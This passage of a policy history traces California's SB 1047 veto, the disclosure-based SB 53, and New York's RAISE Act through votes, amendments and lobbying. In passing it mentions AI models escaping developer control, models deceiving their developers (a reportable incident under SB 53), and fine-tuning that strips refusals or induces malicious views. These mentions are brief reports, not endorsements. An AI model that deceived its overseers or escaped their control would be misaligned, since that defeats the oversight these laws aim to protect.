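On August 28, 48 members of the Assembly voted for SB 1047, according to the roll call on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. They included at least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis. Press accounts give 16 votes against, so the other 16 of the chamber's 80 members did not vote. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 9, though some accounts give 30 to 9.

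The number of senators voting no rose from one to nine during the months when the legislature made most of its concessions. The amendments may still have kept more senators from voting no, since the companies, investors and members of Congress had campaigned hard in the meantime.

The bill did not have enough votes to override a veto, either. In California that takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Senate passed the bill with enough votes on August 29, but the Assembly vote had been six short.

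### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons.

Newsom objected first to selecting models by their cost and computing power. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Some of the backers' concessions had made the bill more vulnerable to this objection. The June amendments had replaced the performance test, which covered cheaper models, with the $100 million cost test.

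Keeping the earlier text might not have helped, since Newsom also criticized the computing threshold. Extending the bill to small models to address that criticism would have placed duties on the startups, universities and independent developers that the backers had spent the summer trying to protect. No amendment could have fully satisfied both Newsom's objection and the objections of these groups.

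His second reason was that the bill did not account for whether a model worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. Regulating by use, as he preferred, makes sense for a program that screens job applicants. It fits the dangers SB 1047 addressed less well, because a model that summarizes email all day may also be able to help someone make a pathogen, and that person will not identify themselves as a high-risk user.

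Newsom's third reason was that he could not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", by which he seems to have meant a study of how the models' abilities are developing. He pointed to work by the federal AI Safety Institute and to risk analyses by his own agencies. In August, by contrast, the professors had relied on their expert judgment that the risks were large enough to justify action, while conceding that the exact nature and timing of those risks were uncertain.

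A 2025 analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly also interpreted the veto this way, saying that Newsom had emphasized an "evidence dilemma". Better evidence would also have strengthened the defense against free-speech objections.

Newsom did not cite free speech or open source among his reasons for the veto. He praised California's "free-spirited cultivation of intellectual freedom", but only to explain why so many AI companies are there. He worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public, which might include open-source development, but he did not mention open models.

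Newsom also disagreed with opponents who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. OpenAI had argued that Congress should handle national security risks from AI. Newsom answered that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

### Explanations for the veto

Newsom may have had motives that his veto message didn't state. His later conduct casts doubt on the first reason he gave, that SB 1047 selected models by size. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power and reserves its heaviest duties for the largest companies. He probably cared more about the weight of the duties and the strength of the evidence than about the threshold.

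Many supporters suspected that company lobbying was behind the veto. Kohler reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and a long list of trade associations opposed the bill. Newsom had an obvious interest in keeping them happy, and he began his argument by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, cited nearly the same figure to show how much was lost by the veto. But the industry was divided, since Anthropic and Musk had given the bill cautious support, and Newsom rejected OpenAI's main public argument. The lobbying could easily have affected his decision without affecting his reasoning, so we cannot tell from his veto message how much it mattered.

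Opposition from Congress left clearer traces in Newsom's veto message. On August 15, eight Democrats from California's delegation asked Newsom to veto the bill, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi soon joined them. Lofgren had complained that the bill addressed "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks" and rested on underdeveloped science. Newsom wrote of guarding against "demonstrable risks" and of policy "rooted in science and fact". Pelosi had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to KQED, and Newsom also called it "well-intentioned". That phrase is a common courtesy, but Newsom's argument about evidence overlaps substantially with Lofgren's. At the least, prominent members of his own party had made it easier for him to veto a bill that Democrats had written and passed.

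Pelosi may also have had a personal reason to object. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) cited a Politico report that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat and might one day run against her daughter for it. That would not explain why the eight other members objected.

The open-source objection probably influenced the veto indirectly, through Fei-Fei Li. Brice reported that Pelosi and her colleagues sided with Li, who had warned that the bill would hurt smaller developers already at a disadvantage to large companies. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Pelosi, in thanking Newsom for the veto, praised him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech". It is much easier for a politician to oppose a safety bill on behalf of students and startups than on behalf of Meta. Li also had a commercial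 interest, because Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her new company, but most people knew her as an academic.

If the backers could have changed the outcome by winning over one more critic, it was most likely Li. The amendments had addressed her complaint about shutdowns but not her worry that companies would stop sharing their best models. Newsom respected her enough to include her in the group of experts he convened on the day of the veto to help develop the evidence he had found missing.

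## 2025: SB 53 replaces safety mandates with disclosure

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, about three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), a copy of the bill from an online archive of AI laws, keeps only SB 1047's plan for the CalCompute public computing cluster and its protections for employees who report catastrophic risks. It has no safety duties and no rules about releasing models. The drafters evidently worked from SB 1047, because the definition of an employee still mentioned "covered models and covered model derivatives", terms the new bill never defined.

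In July Wiener turned this small bill into a disclosure law, and in September the legislature cut the disclosure law back.

### Whistleblowers first

The March text applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train one model. It barred them from preventing employees from reporting a "critical risk" or punishing them for doing so. The term meant a foreseeable risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or a model that escaped its developer's control. An employee who sued had to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

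Wiener described the bill partly as a matter of speech. His statement in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for an April 8 hearing, credits innovation to people with resources and "the freedom to speak their minds". The sponsors said AI companies often restrict that freedom with broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which can forbid nearly everything the law does not expressly protect. California law already protected employees who reported illegal conduct. That is usually enough in an older industry, where a serious hazard probably breaks some safety rule. But dangerous conduct at an AI company might be legal, so an engineer who reported it would have no protection.

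SB 1047 had also protected whistleblowers, but those protections were a small part of a bill full of prohibitions. In SB 53 they came first, and the backers could present themselves as the side defending speech. This argument was more political than constitutional, since the First Amendment restrains the government and not private employers. It was also limited, because the bill protected an engineer who went to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to fix the problem, but not one who went to a newspaper.

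Oakland Privacy, which had offered SB 1047 only conditional support, backed SB 53 by April. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's intrusive rule on cloud customers' records, so the speech argument may not have been the reason for the group's support.

The CalCompute half of the bill addressed an old complaint of Fei-Fei Li's about the public sector's lack of resources. To show how little computing power universities had, the committee's analysts cited a newspaper report that quoted Li and compared a Stanford research group's 68 specialized AI chips with the 350,000 Meta wanted.

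The committee received no timely opposition and approved the bill 13 to 0. The full Senate passed it 37 to 0 on May 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). This is weak evidence that anyone found the speech argument persuasive, because the bill required so little of companies that they had hardly any reason to fight it.

### The working group's report

Newsom had convened a group of experts after the veto, and they published their final report on June 17. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, that the state collect reports of incidents, that whistleblowers get stronger protection, and that outsiders evaluate the models. It did not endorse any bill.

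Newsom had asked for evidence, and the report drew some of it from the companies. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, repeats two of the report's examples. Google had disclosed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with major cyberattacks. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A year earlier, trade groups had called such dangers theoretical. That was harder to argue once two leading developers had published warnings about their own products, although a warning that a model is approaching a threshold is not evidence of harm. The report described the evidence for some of these risks as "unclear but growing".

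The report also gave a reason for disclosure that did not depend on proving the danger first. Tobacco companies had known that smoking causes cancer and concealed it. AI developers likewise know more about their models than anyone else, so the state can make better policy if they have to share what they find. This argument suited the backers, who had needed to show under SB 1047 that the risks justified restricting models. Their case for SB 53 was that the public did not know enough about the risks.

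The backers called the approach "trust but verify", a phrase from the report. Encode AI (2025), one of the sponsors, used it in the first sentence of its announcement of the July amendments. In a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on August 7, Encode AI (2025) and 33 other signatories matched four parts of the bill to passages in the report, and named Li first among the report's leaders. In 2024 Li had been the critic the backers most needed to win over. They could now quote her report, which carried great weight with Newsom, though quoting it did not mean she endorsed the bill.

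SB 53's sponsors quoted the report selectively. It cautioned against using company size to decide which developers a law covers, since a small firm can build a powerful model, but SB 53 came to rely on revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce cited that passage against the bill.

### July: protocols and incident reports

On July 8, a week after the proposal to block state AI laws for ten years failed in Congress, Wiener amended SB 53 to apply to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOPs. These developers would have to publish a "safety and security protocol" and a report with each new model, and tell the attorney general about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

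SB 53 required a developer to describe its tests and precautions "in specific detail", but set no safety standard and let the developer choose them. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer had to publish its reasons for releasing it. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release if the risk was unreasonable.

Wiener agreed to further changes at the July 16 hearing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill to exempt companies with yearly revenue of $100 million or less and to require the others to publish their capability thresholds for deciding when a model had become dangerous. A developer would also have to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed one of these thresholds.

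The committee's most important addition was a yearly outside audit of whether each company followed its own protocol. The audits would not begin until 2030, because few firms were yet qualified to do them. The analysts compared having no audits to letting students grade their own exams, and wrote that the bill's goals "will necessarily require third-party verification".

SB 53 handled shutdowns much more carefully than the early SB 1047 had. A developer would have to disclose whether it could shut down models under its control, but would not need to be able to. The requirement would not apply to open-weight models, an exception the analysts printed in bold type.

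### September: the cuts

The legislature amended SB 53 again on September 2 and September 5. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on September 11, lists the changes since July. The bill no longer required audits, the full publishing duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.

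The attorney general also lost the power to redefine "large developer" by regulation. The July text had allowed this, though only to cover well-resourced companies at the frontier, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected to giving one official the authority. In the final version, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year and the legislature decides whether to make them. This settled the fear, common in 2024, that officials would quietly lower a threshold until it reached startups. It also means that the law will fall behind the technology unless legislators act.

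Some less conspicuous cuts mattered as much. The July version of the bill counted any theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign government could steal a developer's most dangerous model and the developer might have no duty under this provision to report it. The legislature also dropped the duty to report when a model first crossed a danger threshold. The definition of catastrophic risk still covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but no longer covers one that helps a human hacker.

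The September text was stricter in a few places. It explicitly required large developers to "comply with" the document they publish, now called a frontier AI framework. It also gave basic duties to frontier developers below the revenue line, whom the July amendments would have exempted. They must report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and publish a short report with each model covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

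The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8 the next day. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 had enough votes in both houses to override a veto. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### What became of the disputed features

The table tracks the parts of SB 1047 that critics attacked most. The July column includes the changes Wiener accepted at the July 16 hearing.

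| Feature | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; after harm or an imminent threat, fines of up to 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent, plus damages | No duty of care; fines of up to $10 million for breaking the bill's own rules | No duty of care; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models and copies it controls | Developer must disclose whether it can | No shutdown clause |
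| Derivatives | Developer must take reasonable care over copies that others alter cheaply | No duty of care over altered copies | No duty of care over altered copies |
| Certification | Yearly statement of compliance and yearly outside audit | Yearly outside audit from 2030 | Neither |
| Regulator | Board of Frontier Models approves changes in scope | Attorney general may redefine who is covered | Department of Technology advises the legislature; Office of Emergency Services receives reports |

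*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, states that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". A year earlier, Wiener had defended liability for careless developers by saying it restated existing law. That law still applies, so victims of an AI-assisted attack can still sue for negligence.

### Open models under the new law

SB 1047 would have required the lab in the earlier example, which spends $110 million on a model and publishes the weights, to take reasonable care over the version that a startup fine-tuned to stop refusing requests. SB 53 instead requires the lab to publish its documents and keep the promises in them. If the lab's revenue is $500 million or less, it has to publish only the short report.

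Under SB 53, neither the startup nor the firm that spent $12 million adapting the model has any duties. The computing used in the original training counts toward whether a model is a frontier model, but the law covers only developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOPs. This is much simpler than SB 1047's two fine-tuning thresholds. Even if computing gets cheaper, a firm that adapts someone else's model will not be covered unless its own computing reaches that threshold.

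The drafters had also learned to account for open models. A large developer must describe how it protects "unreleased" weights, so the requirement doesn't cover weights it has already made public.

A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving "its" frontier models, but AGORA's copy of the law does not specify whether these include copies altered by outsiders. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups asked the legislature to exclude models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, but it did not add the exclusion. The reporting burden is small, because the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that publishes weights will often never hear of one.

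SB 53 therefore answers the practical objection about open source almost completely, but it does not address the hardest problem from the 2024 debate. The statute does not require anyone to prevent the startup's version from helping someone build a weapon, unless the lab has promised something about it in its own framework.

### From prior restraint to compelled speech

SB 53 gives very little basis for a prior-restraint argument. No official reviews a model before release, and no provision forbids releasing a dangerous one. A developer must publish its report "before, or concurrently with" the release, so it can publish the report and release the model at the same time.

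The duty to follow the framework is the closest SB 53 comes to a restraint. If a company writes that it will not release a model that crosses a certain threshold for biological weapons and then releases one, the state can fine it for breaking a promise that was voluntary before SB 53 required a framework. But the company chose the threshold, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A court would probably find this very different from a censor's veto.

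The law also has less to do with what models may say than SB 1047 did. Providing expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon is the only part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk that depends on the content of a model's answer. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. SB 53 requires developers to write about catastrophic risk, whereas SB 1047 required them to prevent it.

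Requiring companies to publish safety disclosures raises its own First Amendment problem. Courts often let the state require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as a model's release date, but an assessment of catastrophic risk is a judgment on a disputed question. A company whose executives don't believe in catastrophic AI risk must still publish how it defines, measures and reduces that risk, and it could object that the state is making it speak as though the danger were real.

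Several features of the enacted text weaken that objection:

- The company writes the framework in its own words. The law lists ten topics and requires a description of how the company "approaches" each, without prescribing a test, a threshold or a conclusion.
- The final text requires less detail. The July phrase "in specific detail" is gone, and companies may summarize their risk assessments.
- A developer can meet the reporting duty with a system card or model card, the kind of document that many companies already publish with a new model.
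- Companies may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the originals for five years.
- Large developers send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The July text would have made them publish those assessments.

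These provisions also addressed ordinary business complaints, so they don't show that the drafters were preparing for a constitutional challenge. The Chamber of Progress had complained in July of "forced transparency" because it feared that rivals would learn a company's strategy and attackers its weaknesses. The California Chamber of Commerce compared having to describe cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed long extracts from both letters, and none of them mentions the First Amendment.

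One clause restricts speech directly. Under it, frontier developers may not make claims about their models' catastrophic risks that are false or misleading in a material way. The July version had no exception for honest mistakes, and a company that called its model safe might have worried about a fine if the attorney general disagreed. The trade groups asked for a rule against intentional falsehoods only. The legislature gave them less, exempting statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. That protects most honest scientific disagreement, but a sincere statement that a court finds unreasonable is still a violation.

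The September amendments also weakened the bill's findings, which may hurt the law in court. The July version cited "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, while the enacted version refers only to "concern". It also omits a July passage about the gap between what companies know and what the public knows, which was the main lesson of the tobacco comparison. Judges assessing the strength of the state's interest will start with these findings. The findings still describe companies' voluntary reporting as too inconsistent to protect the public, which is a useful reason for making it compulsory.

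### Who changed position

The September 11 list printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection includes more than 50 supporters and nine opponents of SB 53. Four of the opponents would have dropped their opposition if the legislature had amended the bill. By the same count, SB 1047 had 21 opponents in June 2024.

| Organization | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
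| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Support |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Support if amended | On neither list |
| ACLU California Action | On neither list | On neither list |
| AI Alliance, fast.ai | Opposed | On neither list |
| Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI | Asked for fundamental changes | On neither list |
| Anthropic | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Support |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Oppose unless amended |
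| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed |

Oakland Privacy is the only civil-liberties group here that moved to full support. The open-source groups' absence is significant because they had campaigned publicly against SB 1047, and SB 53 removed most of what they had objected to. They may have been satisfied, or they may have decided that a bill this mild was not worth their time. Either way, the backers no longer had to fight them, but they did not recruit them either. The release that Wiener's office issued after the bill passed quotes startup founders, academics and a children's advocacy group, but no open-source organization.

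The founders' support helped counter the claim that regulation hurts startups. One of them was Andreas Stuhlmüller, whose company Elicit builds AI tools for researchers. Another supporter, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained in the same release that AI companies face fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

Anthropic's decision to support SB 53 is the best evidence that replacing mandates with disclosure won anyone over. In its letter, Anthropic praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The bill was close to what the company had proposed in July 2024. Anthropic was not on the July 2025 list of supporters, and its letter describes provisions that the legislature added in September.

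The California Chamber of Commerce also softened its opposition. In August 2024 it had told legislators that no amount of clarification could repair SB 1047. In 2025 it thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and asked for more, including extending SB 53 to small developers of risky models. That request was odd, because a year earlier the Chamber had warned about the burden on small companies. The Chamber said its position was consistent because it had always wanted rules based on a model's risk instead of its size.

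In its July letter, the Chamber of Progress still criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs. That threshold had been in the March text, but the July 8 bill set the threshold in FLOPs instead.

The number of registered opponents rose from none in April to six in July and nine in September, so the September cuts did not reduce it. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the cuts, but all six opponents registered by July were still listed in September.

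### Whether the bill gave up too much

A supporter of SB 1047 could fairly call SB 53 a retreat. SB 53 doesn't let the state stop a company from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass death. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of a company large enough to be required to publish a framework. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation could have been ten times as large, even for the cheapest model the bill covered. SB 53 also lets a company rewrite its own framework if it finds the commitments inconvenient.

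In July, Assembly analysts had explained why disclosure needs outside verification, and their reasoning also counts against the final bill. Without audits, checking falls largely to employees who know that a published claim is false. In September the legislature weakened their protection too. It excluded contractors, including the outside testers whom companies hire to find dangerous behavior, and limited the new protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a problem would have to rely on older law.

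The comparison with SB 1047 is too generous to the old bill, however, because Newsom had vetoed it. Without SB 53, companies would have had only their voluntary commitments, which they could drop. Anthropic warned that developers might otherwise reduce their safety and disclosure programs to compete, and it had reason to want the same rule for its rivals. Wiener's office pointed out that the EU's AI Act has companies send their safety plans privately to a regulator, while SB 53 makes them publish a less detailed version. Journalists, researchers and competitors can then compare a company's promises with its conduct. SB 53 also requires reports of some incidents in which a model deceives its developer, a requirement the office called a world first.

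Dropping the ban on risky releases removed the prior-restraint objection, and dropping developers' duty over altered copies of their models removed most of the open-source objection. Both were major concessions, but the backers probably could not have satisfied those critics without them. The good-faith exception and the confidential reports were minor concessions that made the law easier to defend against a compelled-speech claim.

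The other September cuts did almost nothing to address the free-speech or open-source objections. An audit in 2030 would not have delayed any release or made developers responsible for other people's fine-tuning, and the auditor would have sent its summary to the attorney general instead of publishing it. Requiring companies to report stolen weights would not have affected a developer that gives its weights away. Protecting contractors would have let more people speak. The legislature made these cuts in response to complaints about burden and confidentiality. They may have helped win Anthropic's support or Newsom's signature, but Anthropic's letter did not mention the audits, and the trade groups stayed opposed even after getting much of what they had asked for.

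## 2025 to 2026: the RAISE Act and its rewriting in New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, almost four weeks before Wiener turned SB 53 into a disclosure law. The New York bill still banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, a ban California was about to give up. Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on the bill until December, after Newsom had signed SB 53, a milder law she could copy.

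### What the sponsors changed before the vote

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, has a master's degree in computer science and worked at the data company Palantir for almost five years. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he gave the leading AI companies a draft in the fall of 2024, around the time of Newsom's veto, and a second draft that December. Some companies answered in detail. Bores said that venture capital groups in California chose not to send edits and later were among the most vocal groups spending money to defeat the bill.

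Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version on March 27, 2025. That text, published by the New York State Senate, left out two features that had caused SB 1047 much trouble: a shutdown duty, or "kill switch", and duties on firms that build on other people's models. National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) listed both omissions among the ways New York had avoided California's most controversial provisions. The bill also left out SB 1047's fine-tuning thresholds. Its main duties fell on "large developers", which had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A company that set out to train a model that would make it a large developer also had to publish a safety protocol before it began.

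The March text was otherwise demanding. It required yearly outside audits, protected whistleblowers and set fines of up to 5 percent of a developer's total spending on computing for its frontier models, or 15 percent for later violations. Open States, a bill-tracking site, lists amendments on June 3 and June 9. Together they removed the audits and the whistleblower protections and set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The new limits were lower than the old ones for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on that computing. Twelve days after the vote, Bores went on a radio program to explain how the amendments had scaled back his bill, according to Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025).

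The most important June change for open models was to the rule on harm inflicted by other people. Under the March wording, such harm counted against a developer if its activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Under the June wording, it counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

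In the earlier example, a lab publishes its model's weights and a startup fine-tunes away the model's refusals. If someone used the startup's version in an attack, the harm would probably have counted against the lab under the March wording, because publishing the weights made the attack easier. Under the June wording, the lab could argue that an attack was possible but not probable, and that no design can withstand fine-tuning by a stranger. The attorney general could answer that keeping the weights private is a security measure. It is unclear who would have won, but the lab would have had a much better defense than under the March wording.

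### The release ban and the distillation rule

The June text defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 FLOPs and cost more than $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a computing cost of more than $5 million.

Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one, usually on its answers, until the smaller model can do much of what the larger one does. It costs far less than training from scratch, so a rule based only on training costs could miss a very capable distilled model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview recorded before the June amendments, Bores said the distillation clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek", a Chinese company that had drawn attention with a capable, cheaply trained open-weight model. He wanted the law to cover both the first companies at the frontier and later ones that posed similar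 risks.

The clause would not have caught many such companies, because the $100 million total still applied. The podcast's host recalled that DeepSeek had put the training cost of its V3 model at about $6 million. At that price, a company would have had to distill 17 models to become a large developer. Bores made a similar calculation, using 20 distilled models at $5 million each. The clause also gave the bill's opponents a small dollar figure to quote.

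It also affected large companies that publish weights. They might release a very large model along with smaller ones distilled from it, which more people can run on their own machines. Under the June text, the full set of duties applied to every distilled model that cost more than $5 million.

The most important of those duties barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and publishing weights counted as deployment. The developer also had to describe how it tested whether the model could be misused, modified or used to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk. SB 1047 had left the original developer of an open-weight model with the same problem.

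Bores was more candid about the ban than Wiener, who had insisted that SB 1047 did not ban deploying any model. Bores told the podcast that if a company's own tests showed a model was risky, the state would tell the company "you need to take a pause there".

Like SB 1047, the RAISE Act did not require an official to approve a release in advance, but it let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction over any violation, including a release the state considered too dangerous. Anyone who thought SB 1047 restrained publication had the same reason to object to the RAISE Act.

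### NetChoice's veto request

On June 17, five days after the vote, NetChoice asked Hochul to veto the bill. Its *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025) gave five reasons. The first four were that the bill added to a patchwork of state laws, held developers responsible for other people's crimes, relied on vague standards and would stifle innovation.

The fifth was that the bill compelled speech. Developers would have to describe how they reduced the risk of critical harm, and Hedger compared this to a California law that NetChoice had challenged. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that the law compelled speech by making businesses give opinions about the potential harms of their own websites. The comparison is reasonable, because a company's view of how its model might help kill a hundred people is also an opinion about a potential harm. But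 the decision does not bind judges in New York, because it came from the appeals court for the western states.

NetChoice made this argument last, in a single paragraph. It objected to the publishing duties but did not call the release ban a prior restraint, although the ban was the bill's harshest provision and NetChoice's lawyers know that doctrine well. A governor who dropped the ban but kept the publishing duties would therefore not have answered NetChoice's constitutional complaint.

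The letter's argument about vagueness was probably more useful to Hochul. It listed phrases such as "unreasonable risk", "reasonable protections" and "appropriately reduce", and asked how a developer of a general-purpose tool could know what they required. Negligence law often uses similar words, but companies usually learn what they mean from past cases, and no court had decided a case about a frontier model that helped someone make a weapon.

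### The AI Alliance's campaign

The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, had opposed SB 1047 and also campaigned against the RAISE Act on behalf of open models. It wrote to legislative leaders that developers could not foresee every harm and that companies would keep advanced models out of New York, as Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. After the vote, it targeted Hochul with a campaign page titled *Don't let the RAISE Act drive New York's innovators, researchers, and businesses away*.

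Its central argument, that open developers cannot control what strangers do with their models, was sound. Several of the details were wrong or incomplete:

- The AI Alliance wrote that the bill applied to developers who spend more than $5 million on a frontier or distilled model. That left out the requirement of $100 million in total spending, without which a developer had no duties.
- It said that open developers faced liability for acts they could not predict or control. The three conditions added in June excluded harms that a developer could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented.
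- It said there was no exception for research and development. The definition of deployment excluded training, developing and evaluating frontier models. Other internal uses did count, so the complaint was right about those.
- It said that foreign developers were outside the bill. The bill applied to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating in New York, wherever the company was based, and Bores had written the distillation clause with a Chinese company in mind.

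The Alliance had a better point about incident reports. A large developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Incidents included malicious use of a model's weights and the critical failure of controls that limit how people can modify the model. The Alliance concluded that open developers would have to monitor everyone who downloaded their models, which is impossible. The bill did not require monitoring, because the 72 hours began only when the developer learned of an incident or had good reason to believe one had occurred. But people often post versions of open models with the refusals removed. A developer that came across one would have had to decide within 72 hours whether it was evidence of increased danger.

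The Alliance also called the bill far more onerous than any established framework, while NetChoice told Hochul that it resembled the European Union's approach. Neither group gave her reliable information about the burden the bill would impose.

### How the sponsors replied

Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that the bill was "agnostic" on open source. A company could keep a model on its own servers and monitor it, offer powerful features only to customers it had checked, or publish the weights, which he said would help academic study. It had to consider the risk whichever option it chose. The host, Nathan Labenz, found this persuasive and hoped the bill would push supporters of open models to invest in better safety methods.

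The rule applied to open and closed models alike, but its effect was unequal because only a company with a closed model can correct a mistake after release. Labenz described how cheaply a model can be altered. Researchers had recently spent about $25 fine-tuning an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then expressed malicious views on unrelated subjects. Bores could have defended the unequal effect by saying that open weights are harder to control and that the law should reflect this. Calling the rule "agnostic" was gentler, but open developers could see that the ban would weigh more heavily on them.

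When asked how a developer would know whether a risk was unreasonable, Bores said the law often relies on what a reasonable person would do, which he called a "totally unsatisfying answer." He added that the technology changed too quickly for exact instructions, and that companies would "largely" grade their own homework. He thought the balance was about right, because roughly as many people had asked him for more specific rules as for fewer.

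He told Andrews that the bill held companies to "even less than what they promised" in voluntary commitments under President Biden and at an AI summit in Seoul, and that their behavior had not matched those promises. This is a good answer to the complaint about burden but, like Wiener's similar argument in 2024, it does not answer a First Amendment objection.

The bill's opponents in the Assembly asked about other things. In about ninety minutes of questioning on the floor, members asked why the threshold was 100 deaths when a plane crash might kill 87 people, whether an alphabetical spreadsheet could break the law, and why Congress should not act instead. Bores answered that any number involves a choice, that a spreadsheet is not a frontier model, and that he would welcome a federal law. On cost, he cited an opponent's memo, apparently by Will Rinehart, which estimated that compliance would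 take one full-time employee. That was only one person's estimate, and open developers were more worried about the ban than the paperwork.

Gounardes spoke mainly to the public. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), his statement on the vote, he compared the bill's safeguards to seatbelts and airbags. The bill's allies made similar appeals. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) helped organize a letter to Hochul from more than 150 parents. Transformer listed labor groups, startups, investors and Geoffrey Hinton among the supporters, and cited a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the bill. These allies were useful against the argument that the bill would eliminate jobs, but parents and unions could do much less to reassure people who publish model weights.

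### Hochul's substitution

The legislature sent the bill to Hochul on December 9, 2025, which gave her ten days, not counting Sundays, to act. She returned it with the original text crossed out. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, the replacement text copied SB 53 almost word for word. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the new text dropped the ban on risky releases, the requirement for detailed standards that reasonably reduce risk, and the provisions aimed at future models from companies like DeepSeek.

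Over the next ten days, the sponsors won back some of what they had lost. Companies would have to report incidents within 72 hours, as in the June bill, instead of California's 15 days. The maximum fine would rise to $3 million for repeat violations, although Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The law would also create an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to oversee the companies.

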